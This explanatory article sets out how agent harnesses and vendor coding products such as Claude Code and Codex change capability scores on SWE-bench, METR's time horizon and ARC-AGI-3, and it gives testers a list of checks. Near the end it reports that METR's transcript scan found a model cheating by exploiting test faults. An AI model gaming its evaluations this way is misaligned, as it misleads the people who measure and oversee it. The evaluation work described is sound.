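# Evaluators' agent harnesses and vendors' coding products: how the choice changes capability scores

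## What a harness is, and the three questions a score can answer

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It runs commands, reads and edits files, looks at the results, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, manages its memory, and decides when it stops. Many papers call it a "scaffold". Every capability score for an agent therefore measures the model and harness together.

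Outside testers usually reach a model through its API, the interface that lets programs send text to a model on someone else's servers. They wrap the model in an evaluator-built harness, which they wrote or chose themselves. It is usually simple and the same for every model. Developers also sell the same models inside coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These product harnesses are much bigger programs, designed mostly for a customer at the keyboard. Measured score gaps between harnesses using the same model range from zero to tens of points, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness produced it.

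*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and finds the same seven parts in each: a loop, a connection to the model, tools, memory management, safety controls, coordination of subagents (helper copies of the model) and a way to add extensions. Some of these parts are barely present in some harnesses. The smallest harness, mini-SWE-agent, implements its agent in about 100 lines of Python, while the largest have around a million lines of code. The paper's account of Claude Code relies on a circulated copy of its source, so it is a little less trustworthy than the rest.

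### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a Python project, given a written bug report and a copy of the code.

The harness writes most of the instruction that starts a run. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex's first request contains tool definitions, instructions written for the particular model, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, a note of the working directory, and finally the user's task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the bug reports averaged 554 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one). Claude Code added about 16,600 tokens of its own to each report, the open-source product OpenCode about 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent about 800.

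The harness then calls the model and sets how hard it should reason, how long one response may be, and how much randomness goes into the wording. If the harness leaves a setting blank, the provider's default applies. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with randomness set to zero and OpenCode at the provider's default, so the two harnesses differed in this setting as well as in their code.

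The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to run the project's tests. The harness decides which tools exist, how long a command may run, and whether anyone has to approve it. In mini-SWE-agent the only tool is a command shell, and each command runs in a new process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. Claude Code has separate tools for reading, editing and searching. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude Code can run read-only tools at the same time, and when it denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output.

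The harness then feeds the output back to the model. The amount it returns differs greatly between harnesses for some files and hardly at all for others. In one comparison on document work, *kw-bench* (2026), OpenCode returned 291,000 characters of tool output over the run, Codex 3.75 million and Claude Code 6.78 million. Both vendor products were running a model from another company. Claude Code had turned one PDF into page images, which alone came to more than half a million characters. Because the harness resends the history with each call, its average call grew to about 458,000 tokens. On bug fixing, Liu and Han found little difference, with a typical tool result of between 1,100 and 1,240 characters in all three of their harnesses.

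The harness can also add text to the output. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* used mini-SWE-agent and had to append a running count of commands used, because without it agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

After enough steps, the history no longer fits the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Product harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces old history with a summary. In the versions that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes, Claude Code compacted when its window was about 80% full and Codex at about 90%. The summary loses information, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file because detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a run ends when it overflows the window. That happened in 11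 of 45 attempts when Liu and Han ran it with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, though mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses.

Harnesses have different rules for ending an attempt. Codex and Claude Code stop when the model writes a message with no tool call in it, while mini-SWE-agent waits for an explicit submit command. All three can also stop at a limit on steps, time or money if the tester sets one. A harness also needs a rule for responses cut off by the length cap. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode treated the truncated response as the end of the attempt. With Qwen3.8-27B on a set of 445 tasks, this ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed.

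After the agent exits, a separate program grades its work. That program is also called a harness. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act. For the bug, the grader runs the project's tests on the code the agent left behind. An adapter connects the agent's harness to the benchmark, and it can introduce errors of its own. When METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do autonomously, ran Claude Code and Codex on its own tasks, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. METR noticed and rescored them.

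### Six harnesses side by side

METR used ReAct and Triframe, both in the table below, for most of its measurements. The token counts come from Liu and Han, who subtracted the size of the bug report from the size of the first request. A dash marks a detail that METR and Bolin do not give.

| Harness | Loop | Tools | Memory handling | Subagents | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One action, see the result, repeat | Plainer file editing than Codex | – | None | Much less elaborate than the two vendor products |
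| Triframe | Advisor plans, actors propose actions, raters compare them, the top-rated action runs | – | – | Built into every step | Much less elaborate than the two vendor products |
| mini-SWE-agent | One action, see the result, repeat | Command shell only | Keeps everything; long outputs trimmed | None | About 800 tokens |
| Claude Code | Simple loop that can hand off work | Shell, file reading and editing, search, web, task lists | Automatic compaction | Yes, each with its own context window | About 16,600 tokens |
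| Codex | Simple loop | Shell, file patching, planning, web search | Automatic compaction on OpenAI's servers | – | Elaborate and specific to the model; no count |
| OpenCode | Simple loop | Shell, file reading and editing, search, web fetching | Drops old tool output, then compacts | Yes, through a task tool | About 7,000 tokens |

Apart from Triframe's, the loops are nearly the same. Developers have put their money and effort into prompts, tools and memory, and in the vendor products much of that work assumes a particular model. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own model families, while it has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any. These assumptions became visible in *kw-bench* when the models were swapped. Reading PDFs as images assumed Claude's ability to interpret them, and the non-OpenAI model could not call Codex's patch tool over the connection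 in use.

In an intermediate kind of harness, the evaluator also keeps control of the loop, the budget and the logs, but switches on features that the vendor built for its own model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The harness runs a simple loop with a shell, a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style. For OpenAI models after GPT-5.1, Epoch AI added OpenAI's native versions of the patch and shell tools. A tester's own program can also request compaction, the summarising that Codex relies on, because it is a function of OpenAI's API. The gain from such features may be worth having. OpenAI reports up to 3% more on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API than from the older, widely copied one, as Epoch AI notes in an essay on why benchmarking is hard. But the harness is then no longer quite the same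 for every model.

### What the API leaves hidden

A tester who works through an API sees the text of each reply, the tool calls, the token counts and the reason the model stopped, which for Claude models can be that the model declined the request. Much else is hidden. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server puts its own system message at the top of the prompt, and the customer's program does not control the message's contents. OpenAI returns the model's private reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block. The harness can send the block back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning, but nobody outside OpenAI can read it. The output of compaction is also encrypted, so a tester can tell that compaction took place but not what information the model still has afterwards.

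Testers also can't see how a provider runs the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open-weight models through several hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case the requested level of reasoning never reached the model correctly, and three supposedly different settings performed alike. None of these problems raises an error message, so the model just seems weaker than it is.

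### Two ways of keeping score

Arguments about harnesses constantly cite two measurements. The first, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and the score is the share that an agent resolves. The agent gets the code from before the fix and the text of the original issue, and the grader runs the project's own unit tests on the result. Ninety-three software developers vetted the set, three to a task. By human estimates, only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour. Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and it blocks the network and deletes later project history so that the agent cannot look up the real fix. It had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

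METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid attention to how long skilled people needed for each task, then ran each agent about eight times on every task and recorded successes and failures. They fitted a curve of the form

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. A task with t equal to h therefore has a 50% chance, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks. Long ones are scarce, and METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, estimating the rest. The uncertainty is correspondingly large: in January 2026 it put Claude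 Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Kwa and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a scaffold, so the horizon belongs to the pair, although charts usually print only the model's name.

### The score as a function of its parts

Either kind of score depends on at least five things:

S = f(M, H, B, G, T)

M is the model, H is the harness, B is the budget of tokens, steps, time or money, G is the set of safeguards that stop the model from using an ability it has, and T is the task set together with its grader. Scores also vary by chance, so a rerun with nothing changed gives a somewhat different number. Comparing two scores shows the effect of one of these parts only if the others match, and with published scores they often don't.

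A change can affect H even if nobody intends it as a test of the harness. When METR moved its evaluations to a new software platform, it reran five models on its old tasks. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, had done significantly better on the old platform. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

H and M can interact, meaning that a better harness can add more points to one model than to another. The choice of harness can therefore change how models rank. In this invented example, the figures are percentages of tasks solved, with the same tasks and budget throughout.

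| | Simple loop, safeguards off | Product harness, safeguards off | Product harness, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 66 | 65 |
| Model B | 55 | 73 | 60 |

All six scores are correct, but the ranking depends on the setup. Model A leads by 7 points in the simple loop. In the product harness, Model B leads by 7, perhaps because it makes better use of the extra tools. With the safeguards also turned on, Model A leads again because they block more of what Model B tries to do.

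Liu and Han's results include a case close to this. They ran HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of two harnesses on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. HY4-Preview did better in mini-SWE-agent, solving 26 and then 24 tasks, against 21 and 20 for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model did better in OpenCode, solving 27 tasks both times, against 21 and 24 for HY4-Preview. This is limited evidence, because it is one of 21 possible pairs of models in the study and 45 tasks is a small set. The DeepSeek model's advantage in OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent also shrank to under 2 points on the 445 remaining tasks. Still, the example shows that a reversal can occur in an ordinary, carefully run comparison, and that a reader who saw results from only one of the harnesses would have no sign of it.

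### Three questions

**Which of two models is better?** To find out, a tester holds H, B, G and T fixed and changes only M. For example, the SWE-bench team has a leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with only a shell, to make what it calls an "apples-to-apples comparison". Epoch AI also considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model invites tuning to the test. But a fixed harness can still favour one model. A loop with no compaction, for instance, handicaps a verbose model more than a terse one. The tester can therefore conclude only that Model A is better in this harness, and the obvious check is to repeat the comparison in a second one.

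**What can the model do at most?** Here the tester wants the highest value of f across all available harnesses, with a generous budget and the safeguards off. In the invented table, that is 73 for Model B and 66 for Model A. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and nobody can prove that it is complete, because an untried harness might do better. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's true ability. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with the harnesses tried. For frontier capabilities, Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code. That seems right as a place to look, but a product harness is not guaranteed to score highest, so a tester with enough budget should also run a simple loop and keep the better result. Conclusions about dangerous capabilities usually depend on this question.

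**What does the shipped product do?** A company choosing a coding assistant needs a score for the product harness with its default settings and safeguards on. In the table, this setup scores 65 and 60. Blocked commands and refused requests count as failures because the customer would run into them too. For the same reason, the score is weak evidence of what the model could do in a different setup. The score also goes out of date quickly. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to earlier research that Liu and Han cite, and the releases can change the safeguards as well as the tools. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic starts interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In earlier versions, only subscribers to certain plans started in this mode, so two testers using the same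 model with different releases could be measuring products with different default safeguards.

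## Building an evaluator's harness that does not handicap the model

The best-documented case of a harness holding a model back comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, launched it in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes with a few keys and sometimes by clicking on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so memory matters a great deal.

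The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a human's:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed on a first attempt, and a is the number the agent used. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1% on that level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 others, the "semi-private" set, for official scores of commercial models and reserves the rest for a competition.

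### What the official harness discarded

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace much of the low score to two features of the harness. The score had puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. Some readers had blamed the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, for instance, called the figure "terribly low" and attributed it to a kind of intelligence that AI struggles with.

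One handicap was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and then write a reply, which can be very short. ARC Prize told the model in the system prompt that its entire reply would stay in the history, but the reply didn't include the private reasoning. At the next move, the model had a list of its past actions and a few brief notes, without the plans and guesses behind them, and had to interpret the game from scratch.

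The other was truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. An agent on a late level could easily have lost all record of the early ones, where the game introduces its rules.

OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's reasoning between moves by passing the previous response's ID with each new request, and it replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises earlier messages. A summary also loses information, but it can keep an old rule that still matters, whereas truncation removes messages purely by age.

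With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer restarted its reasoning at each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The experiment is limited because OpenAI ran it on its own model, used games that anyone can study, and reports only the combined effect of the two changes. OpenAI also set the compaction limit at 175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters, though it says the two are nearly equivalent here because its tokenizer turns each character of a grid into about one token.

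The 7.8% shouldn't be compared with the 38.3%, because it comes from different games. That comparison would suggest a fivefold gain, when the measured gain is roughly threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar mistake by comparing the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that official score came from a run at high reasoning effort, because there wasn't time for a run at maximum effort. The two scores therefore differ in games, harness and effort as well as in model. It isn't clear which set of games is easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol did do better on them, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now calls them harder.

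### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private games and with a newer OpenAI model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

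| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

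ARC Prize's summary compares the best score from each harness, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but these come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At high effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so small differences among the Provider Adapter scores are probably not meaningful.

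Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. Extra thinking at each move may have partly made up for the memory lost in the Standard harness. Most surprisingly, Astra scored half as much at low effort as it did with reasoning turned off. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. This is a guess, and with one run per setting, the result may be partly due to chance.

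Astra's higher scores with the Provider Adapter did not come from spending more. At every effort level, the Provider Adapter run cost less than the Standard run, by a third at maximum effort and by more than half with reasoning off. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

### Which change did the work

The Provider Adapter, like OpenAI's experiment, changes several things at once. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested these changes one at a time with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. There were three components to change, because by then the Standard harness's prompt also contained a sentence, absent from the Provider Adapter, inviting the model to repeat in its reply anything it needed to remember.

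| Configuration | Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Intermediate, with notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Intermediate, without notes | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together reached 63 of the Provider Adapter's 72 points without returning any private reasoning. This is encouraging for evaluators who want one harness for every model, because any model can write summaries and notes.

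These numbers are uncertain, though, because each mean covers four games with one counted run per game. On one game, two runs of the Standard configuration scored 58 and 18. In the configuration without notes, returning the reasoning accounts for either 57% or 35% of the gap, depending on which of two runs of a single game is counted. Lencevicius also picked games where the published gap was at least 20 points, so a gap of 63 points is not typical. It still seems safe to say that dropping old messages hurt Gemini in these games and that summaries with notes recovered much of the loss, since the score rose in all four.

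Lencevicius also built a synthetic test to find out when dropping messages matters. The agent sees a fact, works through routine steps until the fact has left its window, and then has to pick that fact from ten options. In one version it can look the fact up again, and in the other it can't. With the truncated window, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna got all 200 episodes right when it could look the fact up and 15 of 200 when it could not, which is about what guessing would give. With the full history, it got all 200 right in both versions. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 200 right with a lookup and 0 without one under the truncated window. Lencevicius says the test's design guarantees the failure without a lookup, so the informative result is that truncation did not reduce success when a lookup was possible.

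Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success rate from 7.5% to only 28.5%. The model wrote down the fact it would later need in just 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact in every one of those episodes.

This suggests that a simple harness is safer when the agent can easily recover information it has lost. A coding agent that has lost part of a file can reopen it with one more command. An agent playing a puzzle game has worked out the rules over dozens of moves and can't look them up. This difference may help explain why METR's simple harnesses kept up with vendors' products on software tasks, while ARC Prize's simple harness fell far behind on games.

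Truncation can also cost more than keeping the full history. Providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier request, and dropping the oldest messages changes the beginning. With gpt-6-luna, the truncated harness used 10 to 16% fewer tokens than the full-history one but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much.

### What counts as a fair harness

ARC Prize, its co-founder François Chollet (who designed the benchmark) and OpenAI have each proposed a standard for what a harness may contain.

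ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every model. In the spring it said that official scores would use no harness, meaning one shared prompt and no tools. It argued that a future general intelligence would not need "task-specific external handholding". It has since added the Provider Adapter scores, but it still uses the Standard harness to compare models and believes that a general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness.

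This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is a real ability, and Astra was good at it. It invented a compact shorthand for objects, controls and plans. One of the notes that ARC Prize reproduces comes from frame 708 of a game, long after a 175,000-character window would have dropped the opening. A model that scores 62.7% this way is showing more ability than one that scores 10%.

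But the same interface can handicap some models more than others. When the harness discards private reasoning, a terse model loses nearly all of its reasoning, while a model that explains itself in its visible replies loses little. Discarding reasoning also weakens the comparison with people, because ARC Prize tries to test humans and machines by exactly the same procedure, yet its human players could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The interface may also have differed between models in July. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface without features that Claude's API already offered, but does not settle it. The Standard harness is defensible for ranking models under one set of restrictions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it was badly misleading as evidence of the most that model could do.

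OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Its argument seems right if the goal is to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, so removing both creates conditions that are rare in training and in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's Astra runs used unpublished games and showed a larger gap than OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. By Lencevicius's count of ARC Prize's published runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished nine of the 25 public games with the Provider Adapter and none with the Standard harness.

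OpenAI goes too far when it recommends the same settings for comparing models. These settings are features of OpenAI's own service, and every competitor has its own versions, so the comparison measures each model together with its developer's system for managing context. Buyers sometimes want that combined measurement, but it does not compare the models alone, and outsiders cannot read the encrypted reasoning or summaries to see what contributed to the result.

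Chollet judges a harness feature by its origin. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general API settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction both qualify under this rule. Chollet concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". His rule looks like the most useful of the three for measuring a ceiling, because a tester can apply it before knowing how much a feature raises the score.

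Chollet's rule is harder to apply when someone assembles a harness from general parts. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents, and its makers' post *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 and describes the harness as the one developers use every day. The toolkit is general, but the program they put around it writes each board to a text file, keeps a log of the game and borrows its approach from PRO-LONG, a harness that other researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. The agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. The toolkit would seem to pass Chollet's rule and the surrounding program to fail it. The post also compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, although the official score comes from the semi-private games and 25 is the number of public ones.

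### When the harness fits the benchmark too well

An evaluator who keeps improving the harness until the score stops rising can overfit it and inflate the score, which then partly reflects the harness builder's work rather than the model's ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two forms of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, the builder has seen the same games the agent will later play. In domain-specific overfitting, the harness contains general strategies for games of this type.

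Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code over its own history. With it, the model solved all three original games in about as many actions as people need. On a variant of another game, TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On the game BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

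ARC Prize interprets this as a success on seen games that failed to carry over to unseen ones. Its example doesn't quite show that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it lists for development. The result does show that a hand-built harness can improve scores enormously in one game and not at all in another, so we shouldn't generalise from a few games that went well. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could handle the format of the games and, with the harness, play at least one of them well, so its 0% on that game without a harness did not reflect the limit of its ability.

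A system can score highly on the public games with very little contribution from a model. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also deliberately built as much human insight as it could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which is listed at 95.3% on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* of self-reported results. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports a perfect score for an agent running GPT-5.6, and 96.42 for one running the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash after it had learned from manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent wrote. Because the second agent had instructions for these particular games, it was no longer exploring an unfamiliar environment, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test.

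### Smaller losses from the choice of API

The way a harness connects to a model can also lower the model's score. Nearly every provider offers an endpoint that imitates OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, and testers are drawn to it because they can use the same code for every model. Epoch AI notes that some providers, including Anthropic, support only part of their features through it.

The effect of the API on a model's score varies a lot. OpenAI reports a small gain from its newer Responses API, but Epoch AI also cites a much larger difference reported by the Chinese developer MiniMax. On tau-bench, where the agent has to help a user played by a second model, MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard Chat Completions one, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking. Both results come from companies describing their own products,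 and a tester can't use them to work out the loss on another benchmark.

### Checks, in order

The order matters because an early fault can look like a later one. For example, if the harness never passes a model's reasoning back to it, the model may seem to have a problem with long contexts.

1. Call the model through its developer's own API, with the features that the developer recommends, and try to reproduce a score that the developer has published. It is worth asking for help. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors, as well as access to the model's raw reasoning.

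2. Confirm that the model's reasoning actually reaches the next request. A line in a configuration file does not prove it. The prize-winning teams in one round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition all built on a harness called Duck, whose settings keep each turn's reasoning. Lencevicius cites a competitor's audit according to which, in the stock code, that reasoning never got into the prompt. Logging a few raw requests would reveal this.

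3. Fill the context window on purpose and watch what happens. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found responses ranging from a crash to a model-written summary, and only one agent, Google's Gemini CLI, that checks its own summaries. If the task depends on facts that the agent cannot look up again, use compaction and leave enough room for it. Three of Lencevicius's runs ended because the model spent the whole 8,192-token allowance for a summary on reasoning and returned nothing.

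4. Give the model tools in the format it knows from training, and count malformed replies separately from wrong ones. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes a harness that accepts either the plain name of an action or a small block of structured data, and that retries when the structured version is invalid. In the two summarising configurations that sent back only visible text, Lencevicius counted 39 replies with no usable action. In 737 steps with the provider's native format there were none, though the study did not isolate the cause.

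5. Read transcripts of failed attempts alongside the exact input that the model received at each step. ARC Prize's staff went through 160 replays and reasoning traces for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI credits that analysis with prompting its own. At first OpenAI also saw only a model that dwelt on each move and made little progress. The explanation came from noticing what had disappeared between one move and the next.

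6. Do all of this on development tasks, then freeze the harness and run it on test tasks that played no part in building it. Repairs such as restoring lost reasoning need no knowledge of any particular task. A prompt that hints at how the puzzles work does, and it should not go in. If the test results lead to further changes, the next measurement needs fresh tasks.

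## Running a vendor's coding agent inside a test environment

A tester can install the vendor's own product in the test environment and run the tasks through it instead of building a harness. This takes some engineering, because Anthropic and OpenAI designed Claude Code and Codex for a person at a keyboard. METR did this in February 2026 with one model from each company and found no clear gain over its own simple harnesses.

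### Setting up the run

The tester should first install a numbered release, switch off updates and record the number. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that most coding products update themselves or press the user to update. A long evaluation can therefore start on one release and finish on another. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding product, they had to drop one because a bug had severely restricted the agent's tools. A tester who installed that release could easily have blamed the model. Fixing the product's version doesn't always fix every component it uses. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, and Liu and Han had to install that program in advance because their test machines were offline.

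The product then has to run without a user, which is fairly easy with Codex. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explains that the web app, command-line tool, editor extension and desktop app all use one harness, which other programs can control through an interface called the App Server. A test program can therefore run the same agent loop that customers use. The test program also has to settle permissions beforehand, since nobody will be there to answer a request. OpenAI lets the program that hosts Codex decide which actions need approval.

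Next, the tester routes the product's model calls through the test framework. The product normally sends its requests straight to the vendor, but in a test, a small program in between can record each request and pass it on. This gives the tester a full log and lets them substitute another model. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built such a program and used it mainly with Claude Code. It translates requests and replies between the product's format and the substitute model's without modifying the product.

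Running another company's model in a vendor's coding agent can cause failures that look like a lack of ability. Two of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tried had a context length that conflicted with a limit hard-coded in Claude Code, and their requests failed completely until the researchers found a workaround.

METR ran Claude Code and Codex through ready-made wrappers from a package called inspect_swe, which connects them to Inspect, the evaluation framework METR uses for its tasks. It added a message showing how much of the token budget was left, so that the agent could plan around it. It also retried API requests that timed out, because a network fault can otherwise end an attempt and count against the model. For the faults that remain, Liu and Han sensibly keep attempts that hit a limit on steps, time or output, since the harness is partly responsible for those, and exclude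 attempts lost to infrastructure faults.

After the runs, the tester should look for tasks where the product did far worse than the simple harness and read those transcripts. METR caught its scoring errors over stray spaces and line breaks this way. This check finds only errors that hurt the product. Reading a sample of transcripts from tasks where the simple harness did far worse would help catch errors that hurt the simple harness. METR's rescoring could only help the products, and they still didn't outperform the simple harness.

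The last step is to scan for cheating, meaning attempts that exploit a fault in the test or break its rules. METR used a language model to scan every transcript and had a person review whatever it flagged. This step can greatly change the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR also believes that a harness's prompts influence how often a model cheats, so a comparison of two harnesses needs the same scan for both.

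### METR's comparison of February 2026

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. According to METR's preliminary measurements, these were the better of its own two harnesses for each model.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample simulates repeating the study, using results the tester already has. For a suite of 200 tasks, a computer draws 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and about a third never appear. It then recalculates the time horizon for both harnesses on this sample and records which is longer. After thousands of repetitions, the share of wins shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

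A share of 50.7% is close to an even split. The 14.5% means that Triframe came out ahead in about 85% of samples, which somewhat favours METR's own harness. The usual standard for significance, a two-sided test at the 5% level, requires a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%, so METR calls neither difference statistically significant.

These percentages don't measure the size of a difference. A harness with a tiny advantage on almost every task could win 99% of samples, while one with a large advantage on a few long tasks might win only 80%. The percentages also don't show that the harnesses are equal. METR's time horizons have wide intervals, so a moderate gain could go unnoticed, even though running both harnesses on the same tasks cancels some of the uncertainty. Resampling also can't detect a faulty wrapper, because the fault would affect every sample. METR concludes only that the products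 don't make "a huge difference" for these two models, which seems about right.

The token budget could have been too small for the products, which might need more tokens than the simple harnesses do. METR had allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every harness. To check whether this was enough, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR measured that agent again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

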